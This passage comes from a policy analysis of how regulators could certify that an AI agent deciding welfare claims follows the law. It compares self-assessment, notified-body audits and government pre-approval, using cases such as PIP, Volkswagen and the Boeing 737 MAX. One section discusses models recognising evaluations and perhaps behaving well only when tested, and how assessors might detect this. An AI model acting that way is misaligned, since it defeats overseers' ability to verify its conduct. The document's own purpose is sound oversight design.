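Trading firms also have their own reason to test carefully, because the owner of a faulty algorithm is often the first to lose money. The American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million this way in under an hour in 2012. This incentive disappears when the firm profits from breaking the law, as in market manipulation. In that area, the regulation requires automated surveillance of the firm's own trading all year round.

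The benefits agent resembles the second case. If it recovers money unlawfully, the agency gains at the claimant's expense, so the provider has little financial reason to look for the error. Self-assessment would need continuous checks on recoveries as well as the annual review. Annex VI could still include the yearly repetition, the internal audit and the approval by senior managers, none of which it currently contains.

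### Legal reviews of new weapons

Legal review of new weapons is the closest established procedure to certifying that a thing can obey the law, and states review their own weapons with hardly any outside control. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers ask, for example, whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target.

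The treaty does not specify who carries out the review, and no international body can inspect the result. More than 170 states have joined, but only a small minority are known to have a regular review procedure. These states rarely publish their findings, so nobody can calculate how often a review stops or changes a weapon. The United States has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s, although it never ratified the treaty. Armed forces have practical reasons to conduct reviews, since buying an illegal weapon wastes money and using it may expose soldiers to prosecution.

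Self-assessment therefore seems to work best as internal legal advice for an organisation that already wants to know whether its system complies with the law. It helps most if the lawyers are independent of the weapons programme and join early enough to change the design, but it gives outsiders very little to rely on.

The Red Cross commentary on the treaty also limits the review to a weapon's normal or expected use, because almost any weapon can be misused. That limit makes sense for a rifle, which cannot refuse an order. But a legality mandate exists largely because an AI agent can refuse unlawful orders, so an assessment limited to normal use would not test how the agent responds to misuse, such as an order from the manager who wants the money early.

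If the agency commissions the benefits agent under its own name, government lawyers will assess a government tool, much as they do with weapons. But a claimant who has lost an appeal has fewer means of retaliating than a state whose enemy uses illegal weapons. The agency also has no military secrets to protect, so the law could require it to publish its legal reasoning and test results before it starts using the agent.

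## Review by a notified body

Under Annex VII of the AI Act, an independent notified body audits the provider's quality management system, examines the technical documentation and decides whether to issue a certificate. Biometric systems can go through this procedure and parts of it apply to regulated products, but it does not cover the benefits agent. Suppose a legislature extended the procedure to agents that decide welfare claims and added a duty to follow a named list of laws.

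*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) found that the procedure largely mirrors Module H1, one of the standard procedures that EU legislators wrote in 2008 for use in product laws. The procedure therefore deals mainly with how a company designs and controls its product.

### From application to surveillance

The provider applies to a notified body of its choice. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the application lists every AI system covered by the same quality management system, with technical documentation for each, and includes a declaration that the provider has not submitted the same application to another notified body. A legality review would also need the provider's register of laws and its interpretation of every disputed term. If the provider interprets leniently when a claimant "should reasonably have noticed" an overpayment,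 the body should learn this from the application, before it accepts any test answers based on that interpretation.

Next, the body audits the quality management system and sends the provider a reasoned decision. The provider must report any intended change to the approved system, and the body decides whether to reassess it. The annex doesn't require the body to check whether the provider keeps up with changes in the law. In a legality review, an auditor could pick five recent court judgments on benefits and check who at the company read each one, when the tests changed, and which release contained the correction. The auditor would have to choose the judgments, because the provider would offer the ones it handled well.

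The body then examines the technical documentation. Where relevant to its task, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if necessary. From thousands of old benefit claims, the body may be able to tell whether the data underrepresent people with irregular earnings, but it has to run the agent to see what it does when a manager tells it to recover money early. For that, the body needs a working copy of the agent, connected to a simulated payment service and given the same standing instructions that the agency uses.

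Annex VII differs most from self-assessment in its testing requirements. The notified body may demand more evidence or further tests from the provider, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. But if it finds the provider's results convincing, it can issue a certificate without ever running the agent. A legality mandate would have to require independent tests on cases the provider has never seen.

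The tests also cover only the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If a notified body saw the agent obey an illegal order, it could therefore refuse the certificate only by presenting this as a failure of accuracy, risk management or human oversight.

The notified body can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means. It must give reasons for the request, and the law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies. Many agent providers do not hold these parameters, because they build on another company's model. The European Union's July 2026 amendment requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers that covers the technical access it needs to comply. A small provider may still struggle to persuade a large model developer to give the body access. Access to the model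 would matter most if the body suspected that the agent behaved well only when it recognised a test. For most other questions about whether the agent follows the law, the body would learn more from testing the complete agent.

If the system meets the requirements, the body issues a certificate with its conclusions and any conditions. Otherwise, it must refuse and give detailed reasons. A provider whose training data fail the requirements must retrain the system before applying again. For a legality review, the certificate should also list the laws covered by the tests, the date of the legal texts, the number of test runs and breaches, and the questions the body left open. A useful condition would suspend the certificate for a particular benefit whenever the rules for that benefit change, until the agent passes new tests. Annex VII itself only requires the body to assess changes to the AI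 system, not changes in the law.

After certification, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again. The provider must give it access to the premises where the system is designed, developed and tested. This rule is sensible for a factory, but the benefits agent operates at the agency. An auditor in the developer's office would not see that the agency's caseworkers approve every referral without reading it, or that recoveries doubled after somebody changed a setting in March. To review legality, the notified body would need the right to inspect the deployer's logs and draw a random sample of real decisions.

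### Who may act as a notified body

An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to a public authority in its member state. The authority checks its independence, competence, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity. *Notification*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that notification is the official message to the Commission and the other member states that the authority has verified and designated the body. Under Article 30 of the Act, the body can start work if nobody objects within two weeks, or within two months if it has no accreditation certificate.

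Accreditation is a separate step, in which a national accreditation body attests that an assessor meets the relevant standards. For Annex VII, the European association of accreditation bodies prefers EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, describe this choice as non-binding expert advice. Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to have legal as well as technical staff. Their knowledge must concern AI systems and the Act's requirements, so a body could comply without employing anyone who has argued a benefits appeal.

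The July amendment added Annex XIV, a list of codes that determines what each notified body may assess. The codes for products and biometrics describe where a system is used, and the technology codes describe how it works. To assess a system, a body needs the right combination of both kinds.

| Codes | What they cover |
|---|---|
| AIP 0102 to 0112 | AI in products under Annex I, Section A, with one code for each product law |
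| AIB 0201 to 0203 | Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition |
| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, and systems based on search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 to 0205 | Machine learning other than generative AI, divided mainly by type of data |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models |
| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

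The last code, AIH 0401, applies to "emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Most current agents run on general-purpose language models, so they seem to fit AIH 0301 too. If they do, a literal reading of AIH 0401 excludes them, even though it names agentic AI. A cautious body would apply for both codes. To assess a voice agent that infers callers' emotions, it would also need AIB 0203.

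The Commission could fill the gap for public benefits by adding a code, but a code for "welfare systems" would still describe a field of use. A legality mandate would require something closer to a licence to assess particular areas of law, perhaps with a separate licence for each country, since an expert in German housing benefit may know little about the Irish equivalent.

Capacity to assess biometric systems was very low at first. DEKRA (2026), a large testing company, announced in March that it was the first body accredited for them under the AI Act. Accreditation alone did not allow it to issue certificates, because a body must also be notified. According to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*, some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate bodies. A provider should look up a body and its codes in the list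 that Article 35 requires the Commission to publish, rather than rely on a press release about accreditation.

### The bridge for product assessors

Bodies that already assess medical devices, toys, lifts and other products under Annex I, Section A may temporarily assess high-risk AI in those products without designation under the AI Act. The preamble to the amendment sets this period at 18 months from 27 July 2026. Bodies qualify only if their existing notification included a check of the AI Act's conditions on independence, internal organisation and staff competence. They must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

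The bridge ends about six months before 2 August 2028, when the requirements for AI in these products start to apply. It therefore helps manufacturers who want an early assessment, but not those who wait until the law requires one. A body that applies on the last permitted day would need to be designated within about six months to be ready by August 2028. The amended Article 43 sets a deadline for applying but does not specify what happens if the authority has not decided by that date.

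Biometric systems have no transitional arrangement, although their requirements start earlier, in December 2027. Where the product law provides for a combined application procedure, product assessors can apply once for designation under several laws and reuse documents from earlier designations, which should save them time.

The amendment also fixed a weakness in the review of products. Jacobs and colleagues had pointed out that several older product procedures include no audit or later surveillance of the manufacturer's quality system, so a body could examine one design and never look at how the company handled complaints or updates. Their article appeared on 17 July 2026, and a week later the new Article 43(3) added the audit and surveillance requirements from Annex VII. These are probably the most important parts of the procedure for an agent that changes after certification.

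### Waiting times for medical devices

Medical devices show what can happen when the law sends thousands of products to notified bodies. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the Commission paid for, surveyed all 53 bodies designated under the EU's two regulations on devices and diagnostic tests. There were 39 such bodies in the spring of 2023. By the end of February 2026, the 52 bodies that handle devices had received about 31,900 applications and issued about 18,200 certificates. Many applications were still pending or concerned changes, and one application can lead to several certificates, so the difference between the two totals is not a failure rate.

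The table shows how long bodies typically took from a signed contract to a new certificate. The percentages are shares of bodies, so a small body counts as much as a large one.

| Time to certificate | Quality system only | Quality system and product |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2% | 0% |
| 6 to 12 months | 30% | 8% |
| 13 to 18 months | 62% | 51% |
| 19 to 24 months | 2% | 31% |
| Over 24 months | 4% | 10% |

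The second column is the better comparison for Annex VII, which covers both the quality system and the individual AI system. More than nine in ten bodies took over a year for this combination. Manufacturers also had to wait for a contract. That wait was less than two months in 65% of cases, but more than six months in about 1,300 cases.

Notified bodies are responsible for only part of the delay. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of results released in August 2025, reports that manufacturers accounted for 58% of the time and the bodies for 42%. In the 2026 survey, only 14 of the 52 bodies said more than half of the files they received were complete. Companies could probably shorten the process considerably by preparing better files. Even so, the EU had to extend the deadlines for many older devices in 2023, to as late as the end of 2028,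 partly because there were too few bodies to certify them in time.

Changes may be an even bigger problem for agents. About 9,700 of the device applications, or roughly 30%, concerned changes to existing certificates. A heart valve may keep the same design for years, but the provider of the benefits agent might need to correct the agent within a week of a judgment. If a body took three months to review each correction, the agency would have to choose between an uncertified agent and an unlawful one. The body could avoid this by keeping a set of tests secret and running them automatically on every corrected version. It would examine the legal reasoning afterwards, unless the change gave the agent new powers.

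The notified bodies reported 989 refusals, about 3% of applications. The most common reasons they gave were that the device fell outside the body's designation (30%) and that the application was incomplete (25%). Neither reason means that a body found a device to be dangerous. Bodies may prevent more harm by asking difficult questions during the review that lead a manufacturer to correct or withdraw its product than by refusing applications, but the refusal count does not include these cases.

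Notified bodies can also treat the same kind of product differently. In May 2026 the Commission adopted a regulation to make notified bodies for medical devices more consistent, according to the consultancy I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update*. Consistency would matter even more in assessing whether AI agents follow the law, because a provider that can choose its assessor has a reason to choose the one that reads the law most leniently.

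EU rules require device assessors to publish their standard fees, but the final bill depends on the hours they spend. At an assumed rate of €1,500 a day, the Commission's 2021 estimate of €3,000 to €7,500 for verification would pay for two to five days of work. A body could read the technical documentation in that time, but it could hardly also audit the company, build a simulated agency and run 3,000 tests. A serious legality review would probably cost many times the Commission's estimate.

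### What the inspectors missed at PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, obtained certification for implants filled with medical silicone gel, then filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel that no authority had approved. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The company's founder later went to prison.

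The German notified body TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system for more than a decade. It visited the company eight times and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder told police that staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland did not examine the company's business records or order tests of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient who had her implants removed, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the unapproved gel.

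In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty under the medical device law of the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left compensation largely to national law.

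Under this rule, a notified body must investigate further only when it has evidence of a problem, but it may never find that evidence if it checks only what the company shows it. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation addresses this weakness by requiring unannounced audits at least once every five years, including tests of samples. Annex VII of the AI Act, written several years later, mentions only "periodic audits" and neither requires nor prohibits unannounced ones.

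The PIP case shows that review can fail even when the legal standard is clear. The implants contained either the approved gel or another one, and a laboratory could have told them apart, but the inspectors looked at the wrong evidence. Similarly, a provider of the benefits agent could submit a well-behaved version for certification and sell the agency a more aggressive one. A notified body could detect this by comparing the digital fingerprints of the certified version and the version in use. It could also compare the agency's payment records with the agent's logs, much as an auditor at PIP could have compared purchases of gel with sales of implants.

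### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

PIP deceived its assessor, whereas a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the assessor has a reason to overlook violations. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and chose and paid them directly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the existing system.

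For the other plants, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain as honest error. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the existing system, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

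This is unusually strong evidence, because random assignment rules out the explanation that better firms chose better auditors. But the experiment cannot show which of the changes mattered most. European notified bodies also work under closer supervision than auditors in Gujarat did, and a body that loses its designation loses a business that took years to build, so the results don't justify assuming that half of all European certificates are false. They do suggest that letting firms choose and pay their own assessors is a risk, and that fairly ordinary rules can reduce it.

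Under Annex VII, the provider pays the notified body and, outside the AI Office's special procedure, normally chooses it too. This is the same arrangement that went wrong in Gujarat. A legality mandate could correct it by requiring that bodies be assigned at random and paid from a fund that all providers finance, and that a public authority repeat some of their tests.

The repeated tests need not be expensive. Suppose a body reports no breaches in 3,000 runs, but the agent breaks the law in 1% of such cases. If the authority repeats 300 independent runs, it has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing at least one breach. A body that knew the authority could check any certificate this way would have a good reason to run its own tests properly.

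### When the criteria are vague

The Gujarat remedy worked because someone could return with an instrument and check whether the first auditor had told the truth. Compliance with many legal duties cannot be measured this way. Jacobs and colleagues note that critics of notified bodies already object that the AI Act entrusts assessments to private organisations under contract to the providers they assess. This objection is more serious when the criteria are vague, because the assessor then has no more authority than the provider to say what the law means, could lose a fee by disagreeing, and can rarely be proved wrong afterwards. An outside reviewer would seem to add least in these cases.

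The EU already faces this problem under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Article 37 requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Some of their duties are easy to check, such as publishing a report on time. Others are open to interpretation, such as the duties to handle notices of illegal content in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner" and to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to society.

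Under the Commission's auditing rules, the auditor gives each duty a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The platform must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor who has reservations about a benchmark can record them and still conclude "positive with comments".

Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. The auditors, mostly large accountancy firms, found that platforms complied with many duties and breached others, so the audits were not automatic approvals. But for terms such as "timely", where the law sets no figure and auditors had no established benchmark, several reports relied on the platform's own definition. If a platform defines "timely" as within five days and usually answers in four, a positive conclusion shows that it met its own standard, which is of little use to someone whose notice needed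 an answer within hours.

The preamble to the AI Act's July amendment makes these audits, together with the platforms' own risk assessments, the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems built into very large platforms. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards. Legislators are therefore already using audits of open-ended duties as evidence about AI, although the audited companies may supply the benchmarks.

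The objection about vagueness is right that a notified body has no good basis for certifying that the benefits agent always recognises when a claimant "should reasonably have noticed" an overpayment. Certifying this anyway would give the provider's interpretation of the phrase unjustified authority. But a reviewer can still do useful work without deciding whether the agent always gets this right.

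The body can test consistency, for example, by giving the agent the same claim twice and changing only the claimant's name, the order of the documents or the tone of the letter. If the agent decides that Anna should have noticed the overpayment but Amina should not have, it is misapplying the law under any reading of "reasonably". The body could also ask several benefits lawyers to decide 200 difficult claims without seeing the agent's answers. Their disagreements would show how uncertain the law is. If the agent sided with the agency in nearly every case on which the lawyers disagreed, that would be good evidence of a lenient reading, even if no single decision was clearly wrong.

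A notified body's right to see documents and test results also helps, because the body can insist that the provider write down how it understands "reasonably", which a provider that assesses itself may never do. If that interpretation is published, the agency's lawyers can reject it, an advice charity can challenge it and a tribunal can correct it. Under Annex VII, the body must send its reasoned decision to the provider but does not have to publish it, so a legality mandate would have to add a duty to publish, with exceptions for genuine trade secrets and the secret test cases.

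A legislature could therefore ask a notified body for a certificate covering the rules with settled answers, such as the ban on recovery before the appeal period ends, and a public report on the vague rules. The report would set out the provider's reading, the lawyers' disagreements and the results of the consistency tests. Before the agent started sending letters, somebody would still have to decide whether the provider's reading was acceptable. A notified body is a poor choice for that decision because it is a private company with an interest in keeping the provider's business.

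## Approval by a government before deployment

A public authority can decide whether the provider's reading of "should reasonably have noticed" is good enough for the benefits agent to start work, and its decision stands unless a court disagrees. O'Keefe and colleagues favour this route for agents that exercise government power. The difficulty is that the authority is part of the same state that will use the agent.

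### From application to appeal

A statute on pre-approval would have to cover six steps.

1. The provider files an application that identifies the version of the agent, its tasks, the agency that will use it and the laws it must follow. The authority checks that the file is complete before any deadline starts to run.
2. The provider hands over the same evidence that a notified body would need for a legality review, and also the tests the agent failed.
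3. The authority runs its own tests, on cases the provider has never seen and with the agency's real settings.
4. The authority approves or refuses the agent and publishes its reasons. The statute has to specify what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. If silence counts as approval, a provider can gain by flooding an understaffed authority with paper. If silence counts as refusal, the authority can block an agent without explaining why.
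5. The authority attaches conditions. It might let the agent decide housing benefit claims but not disability claims, or require a caseworker's signature for recoveries above €500. It also keeps the power to suspend its permission.
6. The provider may appeal against a refusal. Claimants and advice charities need a matching right to challenge an approval, because otherwise most of the lawsuits the authority faces will come from companies that want it to be more lenient.

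### Cars that have to obey traffic law

The closest existing model is the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which lets the Secretary of State authorise a self-driving vehicle that can travel "safely and legally" without anyone monitoring it. A vehicle counts as travelling legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The Act therefore does not require perfect obedience, which no test could confirm, but it gives no figure for the acceptable risk.

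Under the Act, a vehicle commits an infraction if it does anything that would be an offence, or would lead to a penalty charge, had a person been in control. The assessor must assume that nobody can prove anything about that person's state of mind. Speeding counts, because a driver can commit it unintentionally, but an offence that requires proof of intention does not. A drafter could apply the same test to the benefits agent by counting as a breach anything that would be unlawful if a caseworker did it, whatever the caseworker's state of mind.

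The Act is much stricter once a vehicle is on the road. A single infraction gives the Secretary of State grounds to change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's agreement, and a suspicion is enough for a temporary suspension during an enquiry. This is a sensible response to the difficulty of testing whether a vehicle will never break the law, because the Act allows a small predicted risk of a breach but does not excuse any breach that happens. The Secretary of State may decide to do nothing, so a single minor infraction, such as a badly timed lane change, need not stop a whole fleet.

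The Act also makes it an offence for a company to give the minister false safety information, or to withhold information it had to provide, unless it took all reasonable precautions. Individuals can go to prison for up to five years, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. These offences cover information about safety, so they might not apply to a company that hid the fact that its cars illegally used empty bus lanes. A legality mandate would need to make it an offence to conceal unlawful conduct even where nobody was in physical danger.

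Nobody can obtain an authorisation until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. In June 2026, more than two years after the Act passed, the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) put a draft out for consultation and left the details of the authorisation process for a later consultation. The first of its ten principles is that vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code. The Department decided against a numerical target because trials in Britain are too small to produce statistically meaningful results and collision figures arrive too late to help with the decision. It proposes instead to judge vehicles by behaviours, such as anticipating hazards. That may work for safety, but it doesn't settle how many infractions are acceptable. The Act requires a statement of principles only for judging whether vehicles travel "safely".

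The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for type-approval, in which a national authority approves a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it. The automated driving system has to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. The manufacturer must describe how it verified this, including the scenarios and tools it used, the results and their uncertainty. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, then assesses the system. But the manufacturer's signed declaration affirms only that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. A company could sign it honestly while knowing that its cars sometimes break traffic rules in harmless ways.

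Europe has so far limited approvals of fully automated vehicles to small series of at most 1,500 registrations per type each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for the lifting of this limit for cars that park themselves. It added tests, including two scenarios under the heading "Compliance with traffic rules". In one, the car must give way when it leaves a parking space, and in the other, it must yield at a junction. The authority sets the pass marks and can demand further scenarios, and the general duty to obey traffic rules still applies. Two scenarios may cover much of what matters in a car park at no more than 30 km/h, but no two scenarios could cover as much of benefits law.

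A Chinese method for testing whether cars obey traffic rules gives a better idea of the work involved. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, Chinese representatives presented it to a UN working group in September 2025. It divides driving into 12 tasks and has 398 criteria, using simulation, closed tracks and real roads. A comparable list for benefits law would probably be longer, and many of its criteria would require a lawyer's judgement, whereas most traffic rules concern conduct that a camera can record.

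### One requirement with two routes

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving. Manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that their systems comply with traffic rules, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted two parallel texts because countries disagree about who should check a car before sale. EU authorities approve vehicles in advance, whereas American manufacturers certify their own, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

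The first text, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that use type-approval and recognise each other's approvals. The second is a template that other countries, including the United States, China and Canada, can write into their own law. Both have the same technical foundation, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer presents a "safety case" made up of claims about the system, arguments for them and supporting evidence. A type-approval authority reviews it under the first text, while a designated assessor may do so under the second, depending on the country. Countries can implement the template through self-certification or type-approval, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security software.

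Regulation 185 is not yet in force, and the Department for Transport expects it to take effect in early 2027. Countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation of this type (European Commission, 2025). The template creates no duties until a country adopts it, though any country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing. In January the American road safety agency, NHTSA, asked the public whether the draft would conflict with existing US standards (*Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). In September the working group was still reviewing guidance on how to interpret the rules, so two authorities could read the same requirement differently. The FIA, a motoring federation, calls the texts a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

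A legislature can therefore write the requirement for the benefits agent before choosing the route, and can change the route later without rewriting the requirement. The UN rules may also allow a comparison that AI policy lacks, between approval and self-certification for the same requirement. The comparison will work only if both groups of countries record infractions in the same way, and the first useful figures are probably years away.

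### A pass mark for lawful answers

China already makes some providers of AI services wait for official approval. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. In practice, filing means that the provider submits documents and test results, the provincial internet regulator tries out the service, and the national regulator makes the final decision. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. Many apps built on a model that has already completed it need only a simpler local registration.

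The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets out the tests. It is formally voluntary, but providers use it to prepare their files. Each provider builds three question banks and draws samples from them.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test of content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
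| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The general bank covers 31 risks, which range from inciting the overthrow of the state to discrimination, stolen business secrets and invasion of privacy.

The *Interim Measures* prohibit much of this content outright, yet a service can pass when one answer in ten is unacceptable. The pass mark therefore sets a condition for launch and cannot define lawful conduct. An average also does not show where the failures are. A minor risk may have as few as 20 questions in a bank of 2,000, so about ten would appear in a sample of 1,000. A service that got all ten wrong would lose one percentage point. If the benefits agent took the same kind of test, it could misapply every rule on irregular earnings and still pass comfortably. A legislature that sets a pass mark should therefore set one for each important rule and allow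 no errors on a few of them.

The third bank is worth copying, because without it a provider could pass with a service that refuses anything sensitive.

China's tests also show what can happen when a government both defines what is lawful and tests for it. The service must refuse to help someone who wants to challenge the political system, so the refusals protect the state from its citizens' questions. A legality mandate for government agents must instead require them to refuse unlawful instructions from officials.

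### American approval without a licensing law

The United States moved towards pre-approval in 2026 without passing a statute. An executive order in June set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 after a government request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), concluded that these measures amount to licensing in practice.

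A government that can keep a model off the market has the main power of a licensing authority, whatever it calls the arrangement. But this arrangement lacks most of a licensing authority's procedures. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Without published criteria, a company can't know what evidence would satisfy the government, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treated two companies alike. The arrangement is also aimed at the most powerful models, so the government would probably never review a benefits agent built on an older one.

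Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a statutory version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require frontier companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their premises, and would let the government block dangerous training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests.

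The charge deserves some weight, because a large company can accommodate resident evaluators and a three-month wait more easily than a small rival, and Amodei runs a large company. But the plan applies to frontier laboratories, few of which are small, and an informal system seems at least as easy to capture, because companies negotiate their releases individually and in private. In the market for benefits agents, capture would take a more ordinary form. The first provider to win approval would have an incentive to praise the authority's high standards while its competitors waited for approval.

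### Passing the test and breaking the law

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official emissions tests for years because their software recognised the tests and switched the pollution controls fully on. It detected the laboratory procedure, in which the wheels turn but the driver hardly steers, from signals such as steering, speed and air pressure. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen eventually admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

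The regulators' own tests missed the fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to test a few cars on ordinary roads, and their results led the Californian and federal authorities to investigate. The official procedure was public and always the same, which made it fair to manufacturers but also easy to recognise. Since 2017, European approval of new car types has also included emissions tests on the road.

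An AI model may recognise a test without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 found that it had become more common for models to tell tests from deployment, and that this made testing before release less reliable. In November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated, according to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

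A model that recognises an artificial scenario as a test might behave exactly as it would otherwise, or it might behave well only because it is being tested. An authority can't tell which happened from good results alone, and running another 3,000 cases of the same artificial kind wouldn't raise its confidence.

The equivalent of a road test would be to run the benefits agent on real claims as they arrive and send its decisions to the assessor, while caseworkers decide the claims as usual. This works for testing eligibility decisions, but less well for testing responses to illegal orders, which are rare in any given month and which nobody should wait for. The authority could instead insert invented orders into the agent's ordinary work at the agency, sending them from a real manager's account and blocking actual payments. The agent would then have fewer clues that it was being tested. Some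 would remain, so for an agent with power over people's income, the authority should treat all results from before deployment as provisional.

### Approval handed back to the manufacturer

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the aircraft but had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, as American law allows.

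During development, Boeing increased how far the MCAS software could move the horizontal part of the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The software relied on a single sensor. Important FAA officials did not learn how far the design had changed. In its final report of September 2020, the US House transportation committee described conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

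The FAA delegated certification work to Boeing because Boeing had the engineers who knew the aircraft, and the FAA could not have matched them without a far larger budget. An authority approving AI agents would face a similar constraint. With six specialists and 40 applications, it would soon ask providers to run the tests and summarise the results, so the government's approval would rest largely on self-assessment. That may be worse than open self-assessment, since the agency and the claimants would rely on an independent check that nobody had carried out.

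Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and by limiting delegation for designs that are new and critical. A legality mandate could adopt a similar rule. The provider could run routine eligibility tests, but the authority itself would always choose the cases about illegal orders, examine any new power the agent acquires, and read the provider's interpretation of vague terms. The authority should also name who ran each test in its published decision.

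### What drug approval can teach

Proposals for licensing AI often cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this "approval regulation", under which a company must carry out a minimum set of experiments and the government's permission depends at least partly on the results. The experiments matter as much as the government's power to refuse approval, because a company that expects the regulator to read its trials designs better ones, and society learns things about the drug that the market alone might not have revealed.

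Carpenter and Ezell doubt that existing systems of government approval would suit the most advanced AI models if legislators simply copied them. The product is hard to define because developers keep altering a model and build many systems on it. Some harms are so uncertain that nobody can give them a probability. Risks may also spread from one system or user to others, and several companies share the work of developing and deploying a system. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that experience with other forms of AI regulation and better testing methods could reduce these difficulties.

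The benefits agent suits drug-style approval better than a frontier model does, because it has a stated purpose and a known user, and an assessor can describe and count the harm from unlawful recoveries. One remaining problem is that the model's developer, the provider and the agency can each change how the agent behaves. Another is that a change in the law can invalidate the agent's approval, even though nothing comparable happens to a medicine, whose chemistry stays the same after approval.

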